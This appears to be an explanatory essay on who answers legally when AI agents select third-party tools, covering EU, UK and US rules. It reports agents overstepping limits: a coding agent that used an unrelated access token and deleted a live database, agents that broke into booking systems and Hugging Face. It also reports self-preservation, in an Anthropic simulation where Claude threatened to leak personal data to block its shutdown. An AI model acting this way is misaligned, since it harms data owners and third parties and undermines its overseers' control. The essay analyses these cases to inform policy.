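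They also recommend issuing login credentials only for the action the agent is about to take, tightening permissions when the input comes from an untrusted source, and keeping logs that separate what the user started from what the agent started.

This sort of limit would have saved the family photographs in the home example. If the host had let newly installed tools move files to a recoverable folder but not erase them, the owner could have undone the mistake made by the hobbyist's tool. The Act does not require this limit for an agent that tidies disks, but a host can use it to prevent this kind of loss without knowing anything about a particular tool.

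Human approval works similarly. If an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, so the software has to stop and ask for approval before acting. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the answer, so other work can continue. The office assistant could keep drafting a job advertisement while someone decides whether it may send the applications to a company unknown to the firm.

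They also report a rule of thumb that the Spanish data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals. The office assistant arguably combined all three before the manager saw anything. It read documents written by strangers, which contained their personal details, and ranked the writers.

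### Expected adaptation and drift

A change to an agent's behaviour after release is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and assessed it. Nannini and colleagues therefore count choosing tools from a documented catalogue as expected adaptation. If an agent keeps retraining its model on what users do, that may count as a substantial modification, unless the first assessment covered the learning.

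The hardest case is what they call emergent drift. An agent may discover new ways to use its tools, combine them to do jobs outside its documented purpose, or gradually change how it works as it builds up memories over many sessions. No one decides on the change, and it may not happen on any particular day.

The paper's best-known conclusion is that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The provider has to show that the system meets requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and has to keep monitoring it after release. Its evidence comes from assessing how the system behaved at a certain time. If the behaviour later changes, that evidence is still valid only if the provider can show that the change stayed within the limits it assessed. The provider cannot show this, even if the agent is behaving well, when it cannot detect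 the change or tell it from the ordinary variation of a model that answers the same question differently on different days.

This does not rule out every agent that changes. Nannini and colleagues say that making drift traceable would require, at a minimum, regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous comparison with the behaviour originally assessed, automatic alerts when the difference passes a threshold, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. They admit that methods for evaluating such agents are immature, and that nobody has published adequate ones for systems of several agents. In April 2026, they called their conclusion the current legal position. The rules for recruitment are now due in December 2027, so providers have about a year to make their agents traceable.

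When an agent assembles itself at runtime, whether a change counts as adaptation or drift depends largely on whether the tool comes from the provider's catalogue. If an assistant picks one of 200 tools that its provider has examined, the provider foresaw that choice, whereas if it picks from a registry where anyone can publish, the provider foresaw only that it would connect to something. An allowlist, meaning a list of the only tools an agent may use, is a legal strategy as well as a security measure, because it limits the agent to changes the provider can plan for. It works only while the tools on the list stay the same, so the provider also has to lock their versions or check them again when they change.

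### What this asks of the host company

According to Nannini and colleagues, the maker of a general-purpose agent can either restrict the agent's purpose, both by contract and by technical means, or design the agent for the strictest rules that its customers' foreseeable uses would trigger.

If the host company in the office example chose to restrict its agent, it would have to declare a purpose that rules out recruitment and then enforce that exclusion. According to Nannini and colleagues, a general statement is not enough if the agent's access to tools makes high-risk uses technically trivial for customers. So the host would replace the open registry with an allowlist with no CV-ranking tools, and refuse to send job applications to any outside tool.

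Even this leaves a gap, because the language model can rank 140 CVs without a ranking tool and store the result with a harmless spreadsheet tool. The host company would have to block the task as well as the tools, perhaps with a separate check for requests to compare candidates. This check will make mistakes. It might stop a buyer from ranking suppliers, or miss a manager who asks which five applicants "look most promising". Restriction would make the office example much less likely, but not impossible.

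The host company could instead accept that the assistant is a recruitment system. It would then test how the ranking tool treats different groups of applicants, keep logs detailed enough to explain why an applicant was ranked 130th, and carry out the conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, this assessment does not require an outside body.

Each new tool would then need at least a quick check against that assessment. Schnurr suggests borrowing the test for software updates from the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act: whether an update opens new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of risks already identified. A tool that reads interviewers' calendars would probably pass.

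Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that adds a tool for analysing video interviews to a recruitment system it bought, and also uses the system to judge its own staff for promotion. These changes would probably be a substantial modification, and because the retailer made them, Article 25 would make it the provider. If an agent added the video tool by itself, through a search its vendor had built in, then under the argument from design choice the vendor would remain the provider and would have to carry out a new assessment.

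### How far the argument reaches

One objection is that the makers of operating systems let people install almost any program, and nobody regards them as the makers of those programs. The best reply is that a person chooses which program to install, whereas in the office example the host company's own product chose the tool. This reply is good for agents that connect tools without asking, but much weaker if the user typed in a tool's web address or an administrator deliberately switched on a feature that the host had left off.

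A host company could exploit this by adding an approval button that everybody clicks without reading. It could then say that the customer chose the tool, although nothing about the agent had changed. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that no one in that position could realistically prevent. So an approval should shift responsibility only if the person giving it had enough information and time to decide sensibly whether to refuse. The manager who asked for help with a vacancy would have needed to know at least that the tool would rank people and that its maker was unknown to the firm.

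A more basic objection is that no inventory can list tools that nobody has written yet. Nannini and colleagues largely concede this, writing that when an agent finds tools outside its original catalogue, the conformity assessment becomes a snapshot of a catalogue that may already be out of date. Testing every combination is also impractical, since even ten tools over six steps allow a million sequences.

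The usual reply is that a host company that cannot list the tools can restrict the agent until it can list them. This reply is fair but limited. No one has a right to sell a high-risk system that cannot be assessed, and the host company chose to include the feature that causes the difficulty.

Another, more accommodating reply is to make rules for actions instead of tools. Nannini and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which each action inherits the rules of the category above it. "Rank these 140 people" would come under shortlisting, which comes under recruitment, so it would inherit recruitment's requirement for human approval even if the tool had only just been published. The host doesn't have to foresee the tool, but its software must recognise the action, partly from a description that the tool's maker wrote. If the maker writes that a tool will "organise documents" but it scores people,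 the tool could run without human approval.

### Hosts without a company

Volunteers publish some host applications, such as personal agents, as open-source software and may never supply them in the course of a commercial activity. In that case, they have probably not placed the software on the market, and there is no company to maintain an allowlist or run a conformity assessment. Anyone can also change the code to remove the built-in restrictions.

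The view still covers many of these cases. A company that packages the software and sells it under its own name is an ordinary provider. A firm that installs it for its own staff may also become the provider, but then the responsible company is the one using the agent, and the argument rests on deployment rather than design choice. When a private person runs the agent at home, nobody is the provider under this view.

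### The worry about closed stores

Strict duties for host companies could also favour large firms that own closed tool stores. Nannini and colleagues observe that limiting privileges is manageable for an agent with three tools. On a platform where customers can plug in anything, the provider has to set, audit and monitor permissions for every new connection, and nobody sells ready-made software that does this at scale. A company with thousands of engineers can build its own, but a start-up probably can't.

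The draft technical standards also do not cover agents that discover tools while running, so following them all gives a host company no presumption that this part of its product complies. Nannini and colleagues describe traditional insurers retreating from AI risks and specialist insurers covering only narrow ones. A cautious lawyer would tell a small host company to switch tool discovery off. Tool makers would then need the approval of a few large platforms, some of which sell competing tools, and a platform could reject a rival's tool and cite safety as the reason.

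This is a serious drawback, but its size depends on how many kinds of tools the allowlist has to restrict. The list for a general office assistant has to exclude tools for recruitment, credit scoring and the Act's other high-risk uses, which are a small part of what a registry offers. It can leave calendars, maps and translation open to any maker. A recruitment agent would need a much shorter list, but the loss of openness seems worth accepting in that case because the applicants did not choose the agent. Regulators could also require platforms to publish their admission criteria and accept independent audits of tools, so that a small tool maker could pass one audit and use it with every platform.

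## The case that whoever puts the agent to work should answer

On this view, the person or organisation that puts an agent to work should answer for what it does, because they set its goal, granted its permissions and stood to gain from the result. They could also have given the job to a person, or not used an agent at all. The host company can decide which tools its agent may access, but it cannot know that a particular firm needs an accountant, or that a particular home computer holds fifteen years of photographs. Whoever puts the agent to work knows these things or can find them out.

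In *Don't Blame the Bot*, the technology blogger Trent (2026) tells managers that an agent has no conscience and won't face a court, so if a system they deployed did something, "a human created the conditions that made that action possible." Trent also explains why people are tempted to blame the agent. With ordinary payroll software, the business specifies both the goal and the method, down to the query and the validation rules. With an agent, it often specifies only the goal, but leaving the method to the software is also the business's decision.

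Context matters most when the right answer depends on the deployer's own affairs. If a shop gives customers extra time to return goods, its refund agent has to apply the longer deadline. The host company has no way of knowing about that deadline, but the shop can check in an afternoon whether the agent applies it.

### Answering for an agent as for an employee

The refund example comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. According to its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business answers for an agent just as it answers for its staff, even when another company designed or supplies the agent. The CMA expects the business to test the agent, have people check its work regularly and fix problems quickly. If a supplier provides the agent, the business has to check that the supplier trained it properly. A business that breaks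 consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

The comparison with employees is a good one because employers have long been responsible for their staff, even though they cannot inspect their minds. If a junior employee had found an unknown company online and sent it 140 job applications to rank, the firm could hardly excuse itself by telling the applicants that the employee had acted autonomously.

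However, an employer chooses its staff, and no outside company can change how they work overnight or decide by default that they may pass documents to strangers. An agent is more like a temporary worker whose agency keeps giving instructions, which makes it less clear whether the agency or the business is in charge. The CMA's examples also all involve agents with a known job, such as running a marketing campaign or comparing deals. A business can test an agent for a known job, but not with a tool the agent has yet to find.

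On 30 October 2026, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom, issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as explaining how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The statement repeats a position from the forum's March paper on agentic AI. As the law firm A&O Shearman summarises that position, an agent's autonomy does not change an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law.

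The UK regulators hold businesses responsible for the agents they use, but they have not exempted suppliers. The October statement is about *personal* agents, whose users are mostly private people, so the organisation that "deploys" such an agent may well be the company offering it. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, a blog post on the regulators' work, reads the statement as aimed not least at companies that offer agents to consumers. In November the four regulators followed it with the DRCF's joint letter to ministers (2026), which sets out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

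The ICO's position is the most relevant to job applicants, who are not the firm's customers. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously. A British firm could therefore not excuse itself by saying that the office assistant had sent the applications abroad on its own initiative. But the ICO is also looking further up the supply chain. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests of agents and has opened a call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code.

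### The FTC chair's tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability for outcomes the companies had caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest message yet from the Trump administration on liability for autonomous agents in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

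Ferguson had taken a similar position in 2024, dissenting as an FTC commissioner when the agency penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that the FTC was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025, under Ferguson's leadership. A maker of general-purpose agents could cite this history to argue that the FTC should pursue the user instead.

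The remarks in September do not settle that question, though, because they did not set a rule. They followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had both developed those agents and put them to work, so Ferguson did not have to choose between developer and user. According to Zweifel-Keegan, press reports confirmed within days that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the FTC has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do, while still acting against companies that allegedly deceive consumers. The agency might therefore do little for an applicant whom a tool ranked 130th but nobody deceived.

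Ferguson's comparison also fits hammers better than agents. In the home example, the owner told the agent to free up disk space, which it did, but did not tell it to install a stranger's program or delete photographs. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, a training company's commentary on the remarks, takes the rule to be that liability follows the instruction. But an agent works from several sets of instructions, including its builder's standing ones, and the tool maker's descriptions also affect what it does.

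Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, offers a fuller version, which assigns responsibility to the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. In the office example, this rule is meant to identify the deployer but identifies two companies. The manager asked for help with the vacancy and the firm left the permission in place, but the host company wrote the standing instructions, chose the default and probably keeps the most detailed logs.

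### What California's AB 316 decides

California has put part of this view into law. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 only stops defendants from blaming the software. It does not create a new right to sue or make anybody liable. The injured person still has to prove whatever an ordinary claim requires, such as carelessness or a defective product, and show that this caused the loss. Defendants keep their other defences, such as disputing causation, arguing that the harm was not foreseeable or presenting evidence that somebody else was at fault. The law also does not rank the developer, the modifier and the user, and they can still blame each other.

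Suppose the firm in the office example were in California and a rejected applicant sued it. AB 316 would bar the firm from arguing that the assistant decided by itself to rank the applicant. The firm could still argue that it had bought the assistant for drafting and scheduling, had no reason to expect it to send applications to a ranking service, and that the host company was at fault for switching that ability on, because AB 316 leaves open arguments about foreseeability and the fault of others. Both arguments describe the same events, so courts will have to decide how far a defendant can go in saying that nobody could have predicted an agent's behaviour before this amounts to the forbidden defence.

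The home example shows another limit. The hobbyist's file-tidying tool follows a few fixed rules and is probably not AI, so its author may not have developed, modified or used any AI. The host company and the model developer clearly developed AI. If the owner sued them, they could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but they could still argue that the owner was partly at fault for giving the agent access to the whole disk.

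### What host companies leave to their customers

Contracts can settle some of what AB 316 leaves open, at least between the companies that sign them. Host companies write most of these contracts, and their published terms and help pages tend to leave the risk of third-party tools with the customer.

The companies differ most in how much checking they do. Anthropic checks the connectors in its directory but not the services behind custom ones. OpenAI leaves workspace administrators to check custom servers, and Mistral AI disclaims responsibility even for the servers it lists. xAI goes further and makes the user solely responsible for phone calls by its Grok Bot.

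These terms are fairly reasonable when a person picks the connector. An administrator who types in a server's address at least knows that the server exists and can ask who runs it. The terms make much less sense when the agent picks the tool. In the office example, nobody at the firm had a chance to verify the ranking service, and only the host company's software had information about the connection before it happened.

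A disclaimer also binds only the people who agreed to it. The 140 applicants never accepted the host company's terms, so those terms cannot take away any claim the applicants have against it. But the terms can determine who bears the cost in the end. If the firm compensates an applicant and then asks the host company to contribute, the host company will point to the clause that makes customers responsible for third-party tools. A large bank might have negotiated that clause away before signing, but a firm with twelve employees probably clicked "accept", which leaves the risk with the party least able to bear it. Courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers, but small businesses usually get less protection.

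### Authority without knowledge

The main difficulty with this view is that a deployer can have the authority to stop an agent without knowing that anything is wrong. The deployer usually cannot audit a tool server, because the server runs on another company's computers. It can see only a tool's name, description and output, and only if the host application displays them.

One such case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa describes how a coding agent from Cursor, running on one of Anthropic's Claude models, had a problem with its login credentials while working in the company's staging environment, where changes are tried out away from live systems. While trying to fix the problem, the agent found an access token (a digital key) for PocketOS's account with a cloud provider in a file unrelated to its task. Nobody had offered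 the agent a connection to that account, but it used the token to make one and deleted a storage volume that turned out to contain the live database.

A fair argument for holding the deployer responsible is that PocketOS should not have left such a powerful key where an agent could read it. Even a small company can store keys safely, and neither Cursor nor Anthropic could have done it for PocketOS. But PocketOS had put the agent in a staging environment, the ordinary way to protect live systems. If its customers lost bookings, they would naturally seek compensation from PocketOS, which would have to pay for an action it never requested.

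Larger companies have trouble here too. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites an Arkose Labs survey of 300 enterprise leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose sells protection against bots and so has an interest in alarming results, but a firm without a security team would probably do no better. According to the law firm Ashurst, the UK regulators' March paper warned of "many hands", with accountability split among model providers, system providers and deployers, so that businesses and consumers struggle to identify who is responsible.

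Within the deploying organisation, the blame can pass further down to an individual employee. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) criticises the common advice that every agent should have a named human owner. The owner may have approved a system that other people designed, without being able to examine it properly or do much to stop it. The title comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who used the phrase for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In the office example, that person would be the manager who asked for help with a vacancy.

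SmarterArticles also describes a proposal from a group at Harvard to sort agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent. Control is a better test than who gave the instruction, but it does not always make the deployer liable. The firm could have switched tool discovery off, but the host company chose to turn it on by default.

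### Private users and the fitness class

This view is hardest to accept when the deployer is a private person. The EU AI Act does not count such people as deployers, but they do put agents to work. The owner of the lost photographs set the goal, granted access to the disk and would have benefited from the extra space. If that is enough to make someone answer for an agent, the owner bears the loss and the companies that built and supplied the agent owe nothing, which few people would tolerate for any other household product.

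The view is harder to dismiss when a private person's agent harms somebody else. In Australia, an agent reportedly hacked a booking system for fitness classes. If a user asks an agent for a place in a full class and the agent gets one by exploiting a flaw in the studio's software, the studio has agreed to nothing and gained nothing. The user sent out the agent and got the place, so it seems fair that the user should at least give it up and pay to put things right.

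It seems much less fair to treat the user as a hacker. A user who wrote "get me in, whatever it takes" is in a different position from one who wrote "book me into the 6 p.m. class", who would probably be horrified to learn how the agent did it. American hacking law draws a similar distinction. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified to a Senate subcommittee that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which makes it a poor fit for agents that break in unasked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that existing US law covers rogue agents.

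The studio would also have to find the user. Stojan reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose judged legitimate carried no verified information about the agent's identity or the person behind it. A claim against the user is of little use if the studio can see only that some agent made the booking. The host company could probably match the booking to an account, so even a rule that holds users responsible would depend on the company's help.

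### What a deployer can do about the risk

People who favour this view answer much of this by arguing that a business can manage the risk of using an agent without understanding it. Businesses use lorries, chemicals and accounting software that they could not build or inspect. They insure themselves, negotiate with suppliers and avoid products that seem too risky.

Insurance would also help injured people, since a small firm may not have the money to compensate them. But insurers need to know roughly what they are covering, and the risk from an agent that can connect to anything is hard to price. Nannini and colleagues found that traditional insurers are already retreating from AI risks, so the firms most in need of cover may currently find it hardest to get.

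The law firm Cripps advises businesses to test agents robustly before buying them and to seek protection in the contract. A large buyer, such as a hospital group or a bank, can demand that the host company pay for losses from tools that its agent chose, and a host company that wants the sale may agree. A small firm can make the same demand, but will usually have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. For buyers of any size, testing before purchase covers only the tools the agent has at the time.

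Switching to a different agent may be the most useful option. A firm that would have to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prefer a narrower agent with a fixed list of tools, or one that asks before it connects anything. If enough firms chose such agents, host companies would have to offer safer products even if no regulator required it.

This works only if buyers can tell the two sorts of agent apart before they buy. The firm in the office example could have chosen an assistant without tool discovery, or switched the feature off, but only if it knew the feature existed. A host company could easily solve this by leaving tool discovery off by default and explaining plainly what turning it on allows. A business that then turned it on would have made a real choice, and would find it much harder to argue that it should not answer for what the agent connected.

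## The case for reaching model developers, tool makers and registries

In both hypothetical cases, a model selected a tool written by someone other than the host company or the deployer, and a registry may well have supplied it. The arguments for giving duties to model developers, tool makers and registries each rest on different facts, and accepting any of these arguments does not excuse the host company or the deployer.

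### The model makes the choice

In the home example, the model chose the hobbyist's program based on its description and ran it on the whole disk. How carefully a model chooses and runs tools depends largely on its training, which the model developer controls. A host company can add instructions and checks, or switch to another model, but it usually can't retrain the one it uses.

Few companies train these models, but many build agents on them. If a developer trains its model to list the files a program would delete before running it, every agent built on that model improves, including agents from start-ups that would not have thought of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same argument about other risks. For example, they think stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every company that builds an agent to add its own overlapping safeguard.

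They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company, with access to internal emails and a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut Claude down. Claude threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. A simulation can't show how often this happens in real use, but it suggests that a model can pursue a goal in bad ways in any host application that runs it.

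In the United States, an injured person may struggle to hold the developer to account for this. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in legal liability for agents, especially concerning model developers. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Without it, the owner of the photographs would have to show that the developer was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the model, which is hard while nobody has settled how cautious a model ought to be with an unfamiliar tool. Calo does expect negligence law to push companies towards better testing,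 as it has in computer security.

However, a model developer cannot foresee every pairing of its model with a tool. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks arise only once a model is running with particular tools in a particular place. In their example, Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, and the first attempt lost money. Months later, with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic knew exactly what the task was and had already run it twice. A developer knows far less when an unknown firm connects the developer's model to an unknown ranking tool.

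But a developer can train general habits without foreseeing any particular tool. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors for agents that refuse illegal actions in high-stakes settings, even when those actions would advance the user's goals. Since AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, developers would not have to turn each rule into code. A similar approach could work for tools, because a model doesn't need to have encountered the CV-ranking tool before to recognise that sending 140 job applications to an unknown company is risky.

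Training of this sort will sometimes fail, and a clumsy fix also affects every agent that uses the model. Training a model never to rank job applicants, for example, would break the products of recruitment companies that had done all the required tests. It therefore seems fair to hold a developer responsible for how its model generally chooses and handles unfamiliar tools, but not for the result of every combination of tools.

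### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU gives model developers duties separate from those for AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

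Under these rules, a developer must give information about its model to the companies that build on it. The host company in the office example would receive this information, but the maker of the CV-ranking tool would not unless it also built on the same model, even though the model decides when to use its tool. The host company also cannot learn from the documentation how the model will handle a tool published last week. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what model developers, system providers and deployers know, and that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility spread across so many parties.

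Developers of the most capable models have additional duties because the Act treats those models as a possible source of "systemic risk". The term roughly means serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or the EU market that can spread widely through the products built on a model. A developer can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and a developer that does so is presumed to comply with the Act.

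The Code requires developers to evaluate a model with tools attached. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the evaluations must be open-ended and test for the limits of what the model can do and for unexpected abilities. For example, an evaluator might run the model as an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many actions, instead of asking it single questions. The developer must also consider whether the model might fail to coordinate with other AI systems, or collude with them. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

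This duty does require developers to examine the model as part of an agent, but it would have done little in either hypothetical case. The four risks that every such developer must assess are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but only those specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a model doesn't need such capabilities to rank CVs or delete a folder. An evaluation with tools may also show that a model can do something dangerous without showing whether it chooses ordinary tools carefully. Regulators could extend the Code to cover tool choice without identifying every tool, for instance by asking developers to test their models on tools with vague, outdated or misleading descriptions.

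### Why connecting tools does not create a new model

A host company almost certainly doesn't take over the model developer's duties when it connects the model to hundreds of tools. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The guidelines offer a rough numerical test, which the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission expects a modification to be significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original training took 90 days, the modification would have to take more than 30 days on the same machines. The threshold is only "indicative", so a smaller modification could still count. A company that crosses it takes on the duties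 for its modification, and if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too.

Connecting a tool involves no training, so it uses none of this computing power. The host application puts the tool's description into the model's context and leaves the model unchanged. The Commission's criteria include "capabilities", but they apply to changes in the model. A tool changes the system around the model, so it doesn't meet the criteria even if it greatly expands what the model can do. The Code of Practice fits this reading. Under the Code, a developer should test its own model with tools attached, which makes sense only if it is still the developer's model.

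This result seems right, since otherwise a dentist who connected an assistant to the practice calendar might owe the same duties as a company that trains frontier models. But it also means that the assembled agent has no provider under the rules on models. The model developer remains responsible for the model, but those rules make nobody responsible for the combination, however many tools the agent connects.

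Orrick finds a similar gap for companies that lightly retrain a model. The guidelines imply that the original developer stays responsible for the modified version, although the Act does not require the modifying company to tell the developer anything. Orrick advises developers to use contracts to require prompt reports, audit rights and compensation for regulatory fines. A developer could ask host companies for similar reports about tools. That would work well for a fixed list of tools, but where an agent finds its own, the host company could only report what had already happened.

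### The tool maker knows what the tool does

When a tool runs on its maker's own server, only the maker can read the code, and the maker can change it at any time without telling anyone. The maker of the CV-ranking tool knows what data it used to set the scores and whether it ever compared the results for men and women. A model developer can't learn either of these things by studying its own model.

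The tool maker can also share some of what it knows with very little effort. In the home example, the hobbyist could have added two sentences to the description: "Permanently deletes all but the newest of any files with the same name. Use only on a folder of downloads." The model would then have had a good reason not to run the program on a disk full of photographs.

It would therefore be reasonable to require tool makers to describe their tools accurately, state the intended use, flag anything irreversible and announce changes that affect how a tool behaves. They would also have to be traceable. Srinivasan (2026) argues that when agents from different companies combine without a person's direct approval, even perfect logs are not enough unless something connects the agent that did the harm to the party responsible for it. The same goes for tools, since a log entry reading "tidy-files, version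 3" is not much use if nobody knows who wrote the tool.

It is harder to justify making tool makers pay for whatever an agent does with their tools. The hobbyist did not know the agent existed or choose where it ran the program. A knife maker can predict what customers will do with a knife better than a tool maker can predict what an unknown model will do with a function.

There is also the practical objection that volunteers may stop publishing. A hobbyist gets little from sharing a file-tidying program beyond a few thank-you messages. If sharing it could lead to a claim for the loss of fifteen years of somebody's family photographs, it makes sense to keep it private. Some authors would publish anonymously, which would be worse for users because agents would still install the tools, but nobody could reach the author to get a fault fixed. The owner of the photographs would gain little from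 a claim, because most hobbyists could not pay for such a loss and probably have no insurance for it.

Fear of being sued could lead volunteers to stop publishing software, even though people rarely sue hobbyists because there is so little to recover. A volunteer can't know who will sue, and even a small risk may deter someone who gains nothing from publishing. Nobody knows how many would stop. Most of the laws that might apply make some allowance for free and open-source software, which suggests that legislators take the concern seriously.

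Exempting every free tool would still be too generous. The CV-ranking company could give its connector away and charge for each CV it ranks, so it would earn money from a free tool. The exemption should instead depend on whether the maker earns money from the tool's use. Volunteers could still have to describe their tools honestly, which takes a few minutes, and no exemption should cover someone who publishes a harmful tool on purpose. Where a volunteer does not have to pay, a company that profits from the agent should bear the loss, since otherwise it would fall on the person who lost the photographs.

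### The registry can vet, rank and remove

A registry operator can notice patterns of harm that individual users and tool makers cannot. If forty people lose files to the same program, each may think it was bad luck, but an operator that receives all forty complaints can connect them. It can then remove the program, or move it down the search results, for everybody. Removal does not help people who already have a copy, so the operator would also need a way to warn them.

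Operators currently take on very different amounts of this work, from Docker, which maintains the servers in its catalogue itself, to Mistral AI, which disclaims responsibility for those it lists. Security checks would not have been enough in the office example, because a CV-ranking tool can come from a genuine company, contain no malicious code and still score women below men. A registry could do more for the applicants by requiring a label on any tool that scores or ranks people, and by running the tool on sample data to check that the label is accurate. Host companies could then block labelled tools by default. This would take far less work than testing every tool for bias, and it would not depend entirely on the tool maker's own description.

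A registry operator plays a more active part when it ranks tools than when it only lists them. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that uses instructions and tool integrations the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. A registry could similarly sell the top places in its search results. If an agent connected the CV-ranking tool because the tool's maker had paid to appear first, the operator could hardly claim that it only listed tools. Much the same defence has already come up in the law on online marketplaces.

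Any duty for registries has to avoid punishing the careful ones. If operators were liable for missing a problem only when they had vetted the tool, they would have an obvious reason to vet nothing and publish a disclaimer. It would be better to base the duty on the registry's purpose. A commercial catalogue that supplies tools directly to running agents should have to check them to a reasonable standard, whether or not it promises to. A public index that only lists tools for other catalogues to choose from could have lighter duties, such as verifying publishers and acting on reports of harm.

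Requiring registries to check tools may make them gatekeepers, much as requiring large host companies to approve every tool might. Very strict rules could backfire if tool makers left the registries and handed out web addresses instead, because users would then connect tools nobody had looked at. These risks are good reasons to keep the required checks modest and let rejected tool makers appeal, but weaker reasons to impose no duty at all, since registry operators already decide which tools agents find.

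### Lawsuits or new rules in the United States

In the autumn of 2026, the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". At the end of that month, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), AI executives signed a White House statement saying that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports or failure to fix problems.

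In these accounts, the White House speaks of AI companies and their own technology, and offers no rule for third-party tools. "Creators" could mean the model developer, the host company or the hobbyist. The policy also depends on injured people having somebody to sue, which Rossini doubts in the case of model developers. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, roughly shares the White House's aim of controlling AI companies through liability, but he lacks its confidence in current law and thinks three changes are needed first.

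Several proposals in Congress would put more of the burden on developers. Senator Josh Hawley announced plans in September for a bill that, as Roll Call describes it, would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That division does not treat tool makers and registries separately. Stanciuc describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers liable for failing to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. It would not help the applicants or the owner of the photographs. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would go further by holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. At a Senate hearing, Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

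Senate negotiators have a broader draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The override might displace California's AB 316, depending on how Congress worded it. A duty of care could cover how a model handles unfamiliar tools, but courts would have to work out what reasonable care means there.

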